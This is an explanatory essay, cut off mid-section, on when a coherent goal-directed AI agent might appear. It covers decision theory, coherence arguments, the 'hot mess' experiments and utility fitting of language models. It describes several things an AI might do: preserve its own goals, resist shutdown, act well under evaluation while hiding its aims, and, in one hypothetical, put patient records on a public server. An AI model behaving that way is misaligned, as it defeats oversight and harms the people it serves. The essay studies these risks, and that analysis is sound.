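# When might industry produce the first coherent agentic AI system?

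## What would count as the first coherent agentic system?

An AI agent is a computer program that pursues a goal by taking actions, observing the results and choosing what to do next. Most current agents are built around a large language model, a system that developers train on vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. A coherent agentic system meets a higher standard. It competently pursues the same goals throughout long tasks and across different tasks and situations, and it makes trade-offs that do not contradict one another.

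Whether and when AI companies will produce such a system between December 2026 and the end of 2036 depends in large part on the threshold chosen, because all three properties come in degrees. Researchers have not even agreed on what an agent is.

### From language model to agent

A language model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent, engineers add tools and a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. A program sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, such as a command line or a web search. The model replies with either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. The program runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model replies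 to the user instead of requesting another tool. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* similarly defines agents as "LLMs [large language models] autonomously using tools in a loop".

The model in Codex keeps no memory between steps, so the loop resends the conversation each time, and the goal persists as text in that conversation. The model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a conversation outgrows the limit set for it, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. Anthropic reports that models recall information less accurately as the window fills, and that an overly aggressive summary can drop details that turn out to matter later. One remedy is to have the agent write notes to a file outside the window. An agent playing the video game Pokémon kept a running tally of its training over 1,234 steps and used its notes to continue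 after each reset. A long-lived goal therefore depends partly on the notes and the loop, so any test of coherence has to cover the model and its software together.

Models become good at this kind of work through reinforcement learning. The model attempts the same task several times, a program scores each attempt on its final result, and developers adjust the model to favor what it did in the better attempts. *ProCredit* (2026) describes this as a common way to train agents, but notes that two failed attempts both score zero even if one made more progress. It proposes running the success checks after every step so that partial progress earns credit. Developers already use reinforcement learning on long tasks. *T1* (2026) presents a 122-billion-parameter agent for command-line work, trained purely by reinforcement learning on executed outcomes, with some tasks running past 300 rounds of tool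 use.

Such training gives a model practice in completing long chains of actions. But the scoring only compares attempts at the same task with each other, so it doesn't directly reward pursuing the same objectives from one task to the next.

### Coherence within a task and across tasks

*Coherence within a task* means keeping one objective, usually an assigned one, throughout a long piece of work. An agent fails this test if it is told to make a website load faster and is redesigning the logo two hundred steps later.

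*Coherence across tasks* means pursuing the same objectives in different conversations, settings and copies of a model. A company can run many copies of one model at once, each starting from its own conversation, and nothing in the loop forces their objectives to match. Suppose one copy spends three days moving a hospital's records to a new database and rejects every shortcut that would expose patients' data. Another copy, working for a clinic whose staff word their request differently, puts similar records on a public server to save time. The hospital's copy was highly coherent within its task, but the model isn't coherent across tasks, because only one of the two copies treated protecting patients as an objective.

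Conversely, a system can be coherent across tasks but incoherent within them. For example, a chatbot might steer its users towards saving money in every conversation and every language, but lose track of what it is doing in any job longer than twenty minutes.

### Consistent preferences

An agent that completes its tasks and keeps the same objectives may still make inconsistent trade-offs. For example, a purchasing agent might complete every order and always aim for low price, speed and quality, yet prefer the cheapest of three contracts to the fastest, the fastest to the highest-quality, and the highest-quality to the cheapest. No ranking of the three contracts fits these preferences.

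Philosophers and economists illustrate the problem with such a cycle using a *money pump*. The agent starts with A. It prefers C to A, so it pays a trader $1 to swap A for C. It then pays $1 to swap C for B, and another $1 to swap B for A, because it prefers each new contract to the one it holds. After three swaps the agent has its original contract and is $3 poorer, and the trader can start again.

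*Money-Pump Arguments*, a philosophical study of these cases, immediately addresses the obvious objection that an agent that knows all three offers are coming can avoid the loss by looking ahead. The agent can see that if it accepts B, it will later pay to get back to A, and it prefers C to a costlier version of A. So it takes C and refuses the second swap.

A different order of offers closes this escape. The trader first asks for $1 to let the agent keep A and end the trading. If the agent refuses, the trader offers B for A, and if it refuses again, C for A, with no further charge. Reasoning backwards, the agent sees that it would accept the last offer, since it prefers C to A. Refusing B therefore means ending up with C, so it would take B, which it prefers to C. Refusing to pay at the start therefore means ending up with B. The agent prefers A to B even after losing a dollar, so it pays,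 although it could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers. It considered the whole sequence before paying, so the loss comes from its cyclic preferences and not from a lack of foresight.

A second objection matters more for testing AI systems. An agent could say that it dislikes "A at a price, when I might have had it free", and that this is a different outcome from "A at a price". If outcomes are distinguished this finely, any series of choices is consistent with some set of preferences. *Money-Pump Arguments* replies that two outcomes count as different only if it is rational to care about the difference. In practice, a tester has to fix the list of outcomes before looking at the choices, because otherwise no system could fail the test.

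The general result behind all this is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem of the 1940s, named after the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns choices between lotteries, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives its four conditions, or axioms:

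- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B for the agent, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. This rules out the purchasing agent's cycle.
- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Independence*: mixing the same third lottery into two others, in the same proportion, does not reverse the agent's preference between them.

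If an agent's preferences meet all four, there is a way to give every outcome a number, its utility, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. For a lottery L with outcomes x₁ to xₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ, that is

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

Suppose an agent's utilities for delivering a report are 10 for Wednesday, 6 for Friday and 0 for the following Monday. A plan with an equal chance of delivering on Wednesday or Monday has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so the agent will prefer a plan certain to deliver on Friday. The zero point and unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature scales such as Celsius and Fahrenheit, but the preferences determine everything else about the numbers.

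The theorem does not imply that an agent with consistent preferences has a table of utilities inside it or computes any such sum. Decision theorists disagree over whether utility is a real quantity, such as strength of desire, or only a convenient way to describe preferences. A system can also have consistent preferences without having a goal, since one that is indifferent between all outcomes satisfies every axiom. Consistent preferences can therefore be only one of the three tests.

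Demanding perfect consistency would also be a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that typical people do not conform to expected utility theory, and that some philosophers deny that rationality requires them to. A person who cannot rank a career in music against one in medicine violates completeness but is not obviously irrational. *Money-Pump Arguments* defends completeness, transitivity and independence with money pumps, but its argument for continuity only comes close to being one. As a test for AI, *consistent preferences* is best read as a matter of degree, measured by how far a single ranking of outcomes could explain the system's choices. Whether more capable systems must be more consistent is a separate dispute.

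### Assigned goals and goals of its own

None of the three tests measures where a goal came from. An agent can pursue an assigned goal very well and have no aim that outlasts the assignment, and at least one leading developer wants that. Under the heading "No other objectives", OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public account of how its models should behave, limits the assistant to goals that its instructions entail. The assistant must never pursue self-preservation, evading shutdown, or acquiring computing power, data or credentials as an end in itself. OpenAI adds that its production models do not yet fully match the document.

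A model that followed this rule perfectly would have a different job with every user, but it could still be coherent across tasks. The *Model Spec* also ranks instructions by authority, from OpenAI's fixed rules at the top, through its adjustable rules, developers and users, to default guidelines at the bottom. Applying that ranking is itself a standing objective, and a model that applied it the same way everywhere would count as coherent. This is hard to test because almost any behaviour can look like obedience to somebody. The informative cases are those in which instructions conflict or don't cover the situation. If the model resolves the same conflict the same way however users phrase it, that is evidence of a stable objective.

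A system has goals of its own when it keeps pursuing them without being told to, or despite being told not to. Such goals are hard to detect in a system that does its work well. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that success at a task becomes a weaker sign of alignment as systems grow more capable, because a system with the wrong objective may find it useful to behave well. An agent that aims to please its user and one that aims to stay in service will both hand in the report on time. Strong coherence within a task is therefore little evidence of which goal, if any, the system is pursuing.

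Either kind of system could pass all three tests, so a coherent agentic system would not necessarily have goals that nobody gave it.

### Rival definitions and rating scales

Researchers have argued over the word "agent" for decades, and the spread of language models has made the confusion worse. In *Defining AI Agents*, a Duke University compendium, Lassiter and Bent (2026) find no widely accepted definition. OpenAI's definition emphasizes accomplishing tasks independently on a user's behalf, while Anthropic's emphasizes the model directing its own process and use of tools.

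Academic definitions of agency differ in how much they require. *Active Inference* (2026) recounts that the computer scientists Wooldridge and Jennings offered a weak and a strong notion of agency near the turn of the century. By its account, the field kept the weak notion, which focuses on autonomy and goal-directedness, and dropped the strong one, which added belief, intention, obligation and emotion. *Active Inference* argues that the weak notion requires too little. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) is also relatively undemanding. It requires interactivity, autonomy, adaptability and a normative element, and judges all of them by function, without assuming that a system has mental states. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) requires at least five elements, among them a standing intent and the revision of behaviour after feedback, and describes degrees of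 agency above that minimum. *Against Coercion* (2026) has the most demanding definition, which requires a drive for self-preservation, self-generated activity, psychological continuity over time, responsiveness to reasons and a stable personality.

These differences are large enough to change the predicted date. OpenAI's *Model Spec* forbids models to pursue self-preservation for its own sake, so a company that fully succeeded in building what it describes would not have built an agent by the standard of *Against Coercion*. None of these lists includes consistent preferences.

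Lassiter and Bent respond to the disorder by treating "agenticness" as a matter of degree along five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and temporal coherence, which means logical consistency of memory, context and intent over time. They collect existing measures for each dimension. The measures for goal-directed behaviour include a set of scales from *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026). Chiappetta and Mahari wanted a way to tell when a system behaves enough like an intentional actor to need closer oversight, so they score purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence from 0 to 4. Three of these scales are closely related to the question of what would count as a coherent agentic system.

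| Score | Purpose | Temporal commitment | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Has no goal and only reacts | Drops tasks at once | Reasons in contradictions |
| 1 | Can restate a goal but is easy to divert | Persists for two or three steps | Is partly consistent |
| 2 | Keeps a goal within one context or for a short time | Reliably keeps up tasks of medium length | Is mostly consistent, with breakdowns |
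| 3 | Keeps a goal despite distractions | Keeps long-term plans through mild disturbance | Stays consistent in complex, many-stage tasks |
| 4 | Has lasting policies that carry over between contexts | Withstands hostile or very noisy disturbance | Reasons consistently across contexts |

The purpose scale captures the difference between the hospital's copy and the clinic's fairly well. A score of 2 requires only a goal that lasts within one context, whereas a 4 requires one that carries over to others. Temporal commitment measures coherence within a task. Despite its name, the coherence scale covers only whether a system's steps serve its ends and whether its explanations match its actions. An agent could score 4 on it and still keep cycling through the three contracts.

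Chiappetta and Mahari average the five scores and sort the result into bands, the highest of which begins at 3.6. The average hides too much to be a good way of dating the first coherent system. A system that scores 2 for purpose, 4 for temporal commitment and 3 for everything else averages 3.0, and so does one with the 2 and the 4 swapped. Yet the first system finishes long jobs without carrying its goals anywhere else, and the second does roughly the opposite. Initiative also raises the average. A system that scores 4 on everything except volition, where it scores 1 because it leaves nearly all initiative to its users, averages 3.4 and misses the top band, though it might still pass all three tests of coherence. Chiappetta and Mahari describe the bands as provisional and the scheme as a proposal that still needs validation. They also warn that a system might appear to have intentions under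 evaluation that do not last in real use.

Coherence requires that repeated behaviour serve an objective, so repeatability is another inadequate substitute for it. Lassiter and Bent report measures of whether an agent gets the same outcome each time it repeats a task, and whether it takes the same actions in the same order. These measures are useful for judging reliability, but an agent that fails the same maze every time has a perfectly consistent outcome.

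### Dating a "first"

People have already given different dates for the arrival of AI agents because they define "agent" differently. In 2025 the programmer Simon Willison accepted that the year of agents had come. A day later he came across an interview in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said that agents would more likely take a decade. Both men were judging much the same systems, and Willison attributed the disagreement to their different definitions of an agent.

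A coherent agentic system needs three properties that come in degrees, and none has a clear point at which it becomes sufficient. Someone who accepts a 3 on the purpose scale will date the first such system earlier than someone who requires a 4, perhaps by years, even if neither is mistaken about the technology. A sensible bar is the standard of a competent human professional, who carries a project through weeks or months of work, brings the same priorities to the next one, and seldom makes choices that a trader could exploit, while falling well short of the von Neumann–Morgenstern ideal. A system that does about as well in all three respects, with whatever notes and software it needs, qualifies as a coherent agentic system.

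A single system has to meet all three conditions, so the first coherent agentic system can't arrive before the last condition is met. Suppose, for illustration, that agents reach the professional standard within tasks in 2028, in their preferences in 2030 and across tasks in 2033. The first such system would then arrive in 2033 at the earliest. For the same reason, the chance of having one by a given year is no higher than the chance of meeting the least likely condition by then.

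The system counts as arriving on the date a company first has it working, even if the evidence comes later. A company may run a qualifying system internally before outsiders can examine it, and it takes many tasks to establish that a system is coherent across them. The window closes on 31 December 2036, a little over ten years away. No major forecast covers exactly this event, and the milestones that forecasters do date, such as the automation of AI research, are more relevant to some of the three tests than to others.

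## Does greater capability bring greater coherence?

If greater capability were enough to make AI systems coherent, the date of the first coherent agentic system would follow from general progress in AI. Otherwise, a company could run an extremely capable system for years before it had a coherent one. Researchers have defended both views, first with arguments from decision theory and later with experiments on language models.

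### Why incoherence might disappear

The classic argument is that incoherence wastes resources. In a 2008 lecture, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) describes an agent with cyclic preferences among three cities. It will drive in circles, using up time and energy without ever ending up better off by its own standards.

Omohundro expects markets, evolution and self-improvement to remove such waste. In a market, other agents profit by finding someone's inconsistent preferences and trading against them, as the trader does in a money pump, and the losses push the victim towards consistency. Evolution works similarly, because competing species exploit each other's irrational behaviour. But markets and evolution only correct weaknesses that a competitor is already exploiting, whereas an AI that can inspect and rewrite its own design could look for every weakness it has. It would have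 a reason to fix each one that doesn't take too many resources to fix. Omohundro argues that, in the limit, it would behave like the rational agent of economics, which maximizes expected utility.

The same reasoning gives an agent a reason to protect its present goals. If an agent that loves books lets someone change its goal to burning them, it will work against what it now wants. Omohundro allows a few exceptions, such as an agent that gives itself a taste for revenge to deter attackers. He also observes that a system can be irrational as a whole because its parts, each rational on its own, conflict. This could well happen to a company running many copies of one model, since each copy might do its own job sensibly while undoing the work of another.

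Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, puts the argument more generally. He calls a strategy *dominated* if another available strategy does strictly better. His main example is a hospital administrator who has $100 million and wants only to save as many lives as possible. Suppose the administrator pays $1 million for a liver transplant that saves one life and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three. Swapping one for the other would save two more lives and leave $900,000 to spend. To rule out every such improvement, the administrator has to apply the same cut-off price to all the options, say $500,000 per life, even if they would be horrified to put a price on a life. This is only approximately true when single options are large compared with the budget. Yudkowsky concludes that an agent which wastes nothing it cares about will behave as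 if it had consistent utilities.

Yudkowsky admits that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. He adds that a machine far more capable than its human observers might still go in circles, but in ways too subtle for them to detect, so it would look coherent to them.

### What the theorems prove

Both versions of the argument rely on mathematical results. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley sets out the reasoning: theorems show that an agent is liable to choose dominated strategies unless it can be described as maximizing expected utility, and sufficiently advanced AI won't choose dominated strategies, so it will behave like an expected utility maximizer. Thornley objects that no such theorems exist.

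The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem links its four axioms to the existence of a utility function but does not concern dominated strategies. The same is true of Savage's theorem, which also constructs the agent's probabilities from its preferences. Dutch book arguments do concern bets that guarantee a loss, but they constrain only an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem does show that a policy avoids domination only if it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of probabilities, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

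Thornley thinks the argument fails on completeness. Suppose an agent can't rank a Fabergé egg against its long-lost wedding album, even when a dollar is added to the egg. The agent isn't merely indifferent, because an indifferent agent would take whichever option came with the extra dollar. This gap in its preferences seems to expose it to a loss. It could swap the egg and a dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but it ends up a dollar poorer.

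The agent can protect itself by never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. It accepts the album and then refuses the egg on its own, because it has already turned down the egg plus a dollar. Refusing doesn't go against its preferences, since it never preferred the egg to the album. Thornley shows that this policy protects the agent from every money pump for completeness without requiring it to act against its preferences. The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming, and that it can reason backwards from them. The money pumps for the other axioms in *Money-Pump Arguments* assume completeness, so an agent with incomplete preferences can resist those too.

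Some researchers want to build agents like this on purpose. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2025) proposes agents that have no preference between a short run and a long one, which would remove a reason to resist shutdown. No utility function can represent those preferences. Such an agent could probably still pass the test of consistent preferences at the standard of a competent professional, because leaving two options unranked doesn't make its preferences contradictory.

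AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* summarizes a separate objection from the AI researcher Rohin Shah, that any behaviour fits some utility function if outcomes are distinguished finely enough. A robot that twitches at random forever maximizes a function that assigns 1 to each twitch it makes and 0 to anything else. So even a proof that advanced AI must maximize expected utility wouldn't show that it pursues goals in any ordinary sense.

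Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that coherence arguments can matter even if they rule out no behaviour, because they can make some behaviour more likely. The purchasing agent with cyclic preferences over three contracts could become consistent by coming to value the cycle of trades for its own sake. But if it is under pressure to stop losing money, it is much more likely to settle on a ranking of the contracts.

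Another answer is to restrict what the agent can care about. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, Wentworth and Lorell (2024) consider a world in which the result of every action is certain and only the state of the world at a fixed final time has value. Twitches then have no value in themselves, so the agent's behaviour can reveal something about its values. If an agent ends up in Paris when it could have reached Rome, and from another starting point ends up in Rome when it could have reached Paris, both choices fit its values only if it ranks the two cities equally.

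Training partly justifies the assumption that an AI cares only about outcomes, which mathematics alone doesn't require. Developers who score an agent on its final result penalize every detour that lowers the score, and a model that traded contracts in circles would score lower than one that didn't.

The argument from wasted resources therefore gives reason to expect that training and competition will reduce incoherence wherever it hurts performance, but it doesn't prove that more capable systems must be coherent. The pressure toward coherence is strongest within a task, since an agent that loses track of its objective usually fails. It is much weaker across tasks, because two copies of a model can have different priorities in unrelated jobs without either job going badly.

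### The hot mess hypothesis

*The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2023) proposes that more intelligent agents tend to be less coherent. People seem to be the most intelligent creatures, Sohl-Dickstein observes, and they sabotage themselves and keep changing their goals. When language models misbehaved, they were almost never pursuing another clear goal. Their failures depended on small details, such as the wording of a prompt or the random numbers used to generate text. His explanation is that acting only for one well-defined goal is a severe constraint on a system, and that this constraint becomes harder to satisfy as the system grows more complex.

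Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea with a survey of 14 acquaintances who had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed 60 entities, made up of machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people then ranked the entities by intelligence, and six ranked them by coherence. One person took two roles, but nobody ranked both qualities. He didn't tell them his hypothesis, and he shuffled the starting order for each person. He phrased the question about coherence in several ways, asking how well a single fixed utility function could explain an entity's behaviour, how well that behaviour fitted a self-consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoided undermining itself.

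In Sohl-Dickstein's survey, one group ranked living creatures, organizations and machine learning models by intelligence, and another ranked them by coherence. In all three categories, the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The raters also judged machine learning models to be far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence. They mostly agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, which suggests that they understood the coherence question differently. Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and its results suggestive rather than definitive.

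The survey's sense of coherence has little to do with the power to achieve outcomes. An observer can explain nearly everything a limpet does with one or two goals. A port authority's behavior can't be explained so simply, yet it can build a breakwater and a limpet can't. Having many goals is also different from having contradictory ones. A person who wants to raise children, play the cello and run a bakery is harder to describe than a thermostat, but may still divide the week sensibly among those goals. Sohl-Dickstein himself raises a version of this problem when he suggests that crows may be just as coherent as sea anemones and merely do more things that people don't understand.

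The choice of entities may also have produced some of the pattern. People listed organizations and individuals they had heard of. If a company can become well known through either brilliance or single-mindedness, companies that lack both will rarely be listed. The brilliant companies on the list will then look less single-minded than the rest, even if the two qualities are unrelated among companies in general. This explanation works less well for plants and animals.

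Even if the hypothesis is right, less coherent systems could be more effective. Sohl-Dickstein suggests thinking of effectiveness as roughly capability multiplied by the fraction of it that the system applies coherently. On an arbitrary scale, a system with a capability of 10 that applies 80% of it coherently has an effectiveness of 8, while one with a capability of 100 that applies 30% has an effectiveness of 30.

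This complicates Omohundro's argument, because markets reward capability multiplied by coherence. If raising capability is cheaper than raising coherence, companies could keep building more useful systems without making them much more coherent. But coherence is a fraction that can't exceed 1, and a company whose systems waste 70% of their ability has an obvious reason to improve it. Sohl-Dickstein also allows that a sufficiently intelligent system might examine its own behaviour and make itself more coherent, much as Omohundro predicted. He proposes watching for the point where intelligence and coherence begin to rise together.

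### Measuring how models fail

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured coherence instead of relying on raters' opinions. The team, which included Sohl-Dickstein, did the research during an Anthropic fellowship programme in summer 2025. They gave a model the same task many times and checked whether it kept making the same mistake. A system that consistently pursued the wrong goal would fail the same way each time, whereas an incoherent system, or "hot mess", would fail in different ways.

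The team split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is the average squared distance between the individual answers and their average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / error

Suppose the right answer is 10 and three models each answer four times.

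| Answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 14, 14, 14 | 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| 6, 14, 6, 14 | 10 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| 10, 14, 10, 14 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |

The first two models miss by 4 every time, so both have a squared error of 16. But the first always misses in the same direction, while the second model's misses cancel out on average. The third model is right half the time and has half the error of the first, but its error-incoherence is higher. Error-incoherence describes the kind of errors a model makes, regardless of how many.

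Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. The tasks included difficult science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), real software problems for an agent to fix (SWE-bench), and questions about a model's attitudes to matters such as its own survival. Unless they noted otherwise, they collected at least 30 attempts per question, each with a different random seed.

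Multiple-choice answers aren't numbers, so the team used a formula for probabilities instead. If y stands for the correct answer, f for the probabilities a model gives to the options on one attempt, and f̄ for the average of those probabilities over all attempts (a geometric mean, rescaled to sum to 1), then

error = D(y ‖ f̄) + average of D(f̄ ‖ f)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term corresponds to bias² and the second to variance. Two other standard formulas gave similar results.

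For programming tasks, the team recorded whether the agent's code passed (1) or failed (0) each of the task's automatic tests. Suppose a task has four tests and the agent fails exactly one on each attempt. Its error-incoherence is 0 if it always fails the same test and 0.75 if it fails each of the four equally often.

This second figure is also the agent's pass rate on each test, because error-incoherence on a single pass-or-fail test equals the pass rate. If an agent passes a test with probability p, then bias² is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). These add up to an error of 1 − p, and dividing the variance by the error gives p.

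### What the experiments found

In the clearest result, Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by how much reasoning a model did on them and found that error-incoherence rose with the amount of reasoning for every model and kind of task. On SWE-bench, it rose with the number of actions the agent took. In one of their examples, Claude Sonnet 4 answered a question about disconnection differently on nearly every attempt.

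Models reason longer on harder questions, so difficulty might explain the pattern. To check this, the team split the attempts at each question by median reasoning length. Error-incoherence was much higher in the longer half, although accuracy was about the same in both. On SWE-bench, error-incoherence was also higher in attempts with more actions.

On any one pass-or-fail test, a lower pass rate means lower error-incoherence, so harder tasks don't raise the measure simply by producing more mistakes and therefore more random ones. For the measure to rise on longer programming tasks, a larger share of the failures must be on tests that the agent passes on other attempts.

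Developers can also set a reasoning budget, which controls how much a model reasons. A larger budget slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. This effect was much smaller than the difference between naturally long and short attempts. The team suspects that a larger budget gives models more chance to go back and correct themselves, but the companies haven't published how their budgets work.

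Model size had a more mixed effect. The team tested Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on MMLU questions, grouped by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Bigger models made fewer errors in every group. Their remaining errors also became more consistent on the easiest questions, but error-incoherence stayed level or rose on the hardest, though that trend was noisy. As models grew, bias fell at a similar rate in every group, but variance fell much more slowly on hard questions, so it made up more of the remaining error.

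The team examined the same contrast in a controlled setting by training small language models to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical landscape. The landscape had the form

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b)

where x is the current position, b the lowest point and A a matrix that sets the steepness in each direction. The steepest direction curved 50 times as sharply as the shallowest, which makes a long, narrow valley. Each model learned to predict the optimizer's next step from its current position. The team then let the models run on their own predictions, so that any mistake affected every later step.

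Error-incoherence rose as these runs went on. Larger models got closer to the lowest point, but they reduced bias much faster than variance. A model that improves this way learns the right direction before it learns to follow it reliably. For example, suppose a model starts with bias² and variance both at 8, and each increase in size cuts bias² tenfold but only halves the variance. Error falls from 16 to 4.8 and then to about 2.1, while error-incoherence, the ratio of variance to total error, rises from 0.5 to 0.83 and then to 0.96.

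Averaging several answers reduces error-incoherence. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, as statistical theory predicts, while bias stayed the same. If bias² is 4 and variance is 16, averaging four answers cuts variance to 4 and error-incoherence from 0.8 to 0.5. But an agent can't average actions it can take only once, such as deleting a customer's files. The researchers expect other forms of error correction to have a similar effect, but an agent would need forms that catch mistakes as it works.

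### What survives the critique

Hägele and colleagues concluded that when advanced AI fails at complex work, its failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In February 2026, a critic writing as RobertM argued in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that their headline claim about model size is basically false. He argued that larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of the comparisons between sizes.

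His more fundamental objection is to the ratio itself. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would have an error-incoherence of almost exactly 1, even though it would hardly ever be wrong. By the same measure, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly coherent. On the programming tests, too, an agent that fails a test once in a thousand attempts has an error-incoherence of 0.999 on that test.

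Sohl-Dickstein replied that a model whose few errors are nearly all random would indeed be safer, because any unintended goal it pursued would vary between copies and over time. He also defended simple, measurable definitions as some of the best available predictors of how superintelligent systems will behave. The first reply is reasonable about safety, but the ratio still doesn't measure whether a system is coherent overall. An agent that completes 99% of its month-long projects and fails the rest at random would easily meet the professional standard within tasks, even though its error-incoherence would be close to 1.

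Hägele and colleagues have since narrowed their wording. The abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* on the website of ICLR, a machine learning conference, says that models become more incoherent the longer they reason. The revised paper says that models' failures become more incoherent, and uses the term "error-incoherence". In a revised summary, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, and call the effect of reasoning length their most robust finding.

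*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* accepts that longer reasoning is correlated with more inconsistent answers, but questions whether this reflects anything about the models. On many questions, a short chain of plausible reasoning might lead to only one or two of the possible answers, while a longer chain could lead to several. Longer attempts would then produce more varied answers whichever model wrote them. Comparing attempts at the same question doesn't exclude this explanation. The objection matters for learning whether long reasoning causes inconsistency, but much less for deciding whether to trust an agent with a long job, since the answers vary either way.

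The team's theoretical case for expecting incoherence is weaker than their data. They point out that systems that optimize a fixed objective are a vanishingly small fraction of all possible systems of the relevant mathematical kind. The same is true of systems that write grammatical English, yet developers now routinely produce those because training selects for them. A better argument is that random errors accumulate over a long sequence of actions unless something corrects them. This would make checking and recovery especially important for coherence within a task.

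Both the measurements and the critique omit some kinds of failure. To calculate bias, the team needed tasks with a known right answer, and they believed that training had not rewarded the wrong thing on those tasks. They warn that where it does, the resulting errors could make up most of those that remain as models improve. RobertM adds that the paper more or less assumes that no model deliberately hides its aims. A model that did could behave well in every test and pursue those aims later, and its test errors would not reveal them.

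The experiments are evidence against the idea that scale alone makes a model's failures consistent. They don't show that more capable systems become worse at holding an objective, because the measure excludes how often a system succeeds. They also didn't compare a model's objectives across tasks or test for contradictory preferences, which are two of the three tests of a coherent agentic system. The models all date from 2025, and nobody appears to have published a replication on newer ones. The longest tasks were single software fixes, which take a small fraction of the weeks or months of work that the professional standard requires.

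## Do current models hold stable preferences and goals?

Researchers have mostly studied language models' preferences by asking the models to choose between hypothetical outcomes, and their goals by watching them act in small simulated worlds and long conversations.

### Fitting a utility function

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed these in pairs to 23 models, asked which state of the world each model would prefer, and accepted only "A" or "B". They asked each question repeatedly, with the options in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

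The team then fitted a Thurstonian model, which represents the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with an average μ and a spread σ. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If x has an average utility of 1, y has an average of 0, and both have a spread of 1, the formula gives Φ(0.71), or 76%. The spreads allow for some inconsistent answers. The better the fitted numbers predict a model's choices, the closer those choices come to following a single ranking.

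The fit improved steadily with capability, as measured by the general knowledge test MMLU. Cycles also became rarer. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of random triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with 25% if choices were made by coin toss. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models chose the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

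Some of the rankings were unwelcome. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny favouring any country when asked directly. OpenAI probably didn't intend that ranking, so the consistency of the models' choices doesn't seem to come from reciting approved values.

The basic result has held up in newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. The utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices held out from the fitting. Small models have largely caught up with larger ones, at least on this test. Qwen3.5-9B, with about 9 billion parameters, scored 93.6%, almost the same as the far larger DeepSeek-V3.2.

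### Changing one thing at a time

Fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices is easier than predicting how a model will choose when the options change. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, therefore took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and turned each into a ladder of seven versions. Each ladder varies only one property, with the original in the middle, three progressively worse versions below and three progressively better ones above. A ladder about a recession, for example, might run from a decade of collapse to a few months of slow growth.

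Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the ladders, and human reviewers marked 35 for revision. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each step was a clear improvement, and 100 of the 146 ladders remained. The team compared every rung with 30 fixed statements from outside the ladder, 20 times each, in 16 model configurations, with reasoning on or off.

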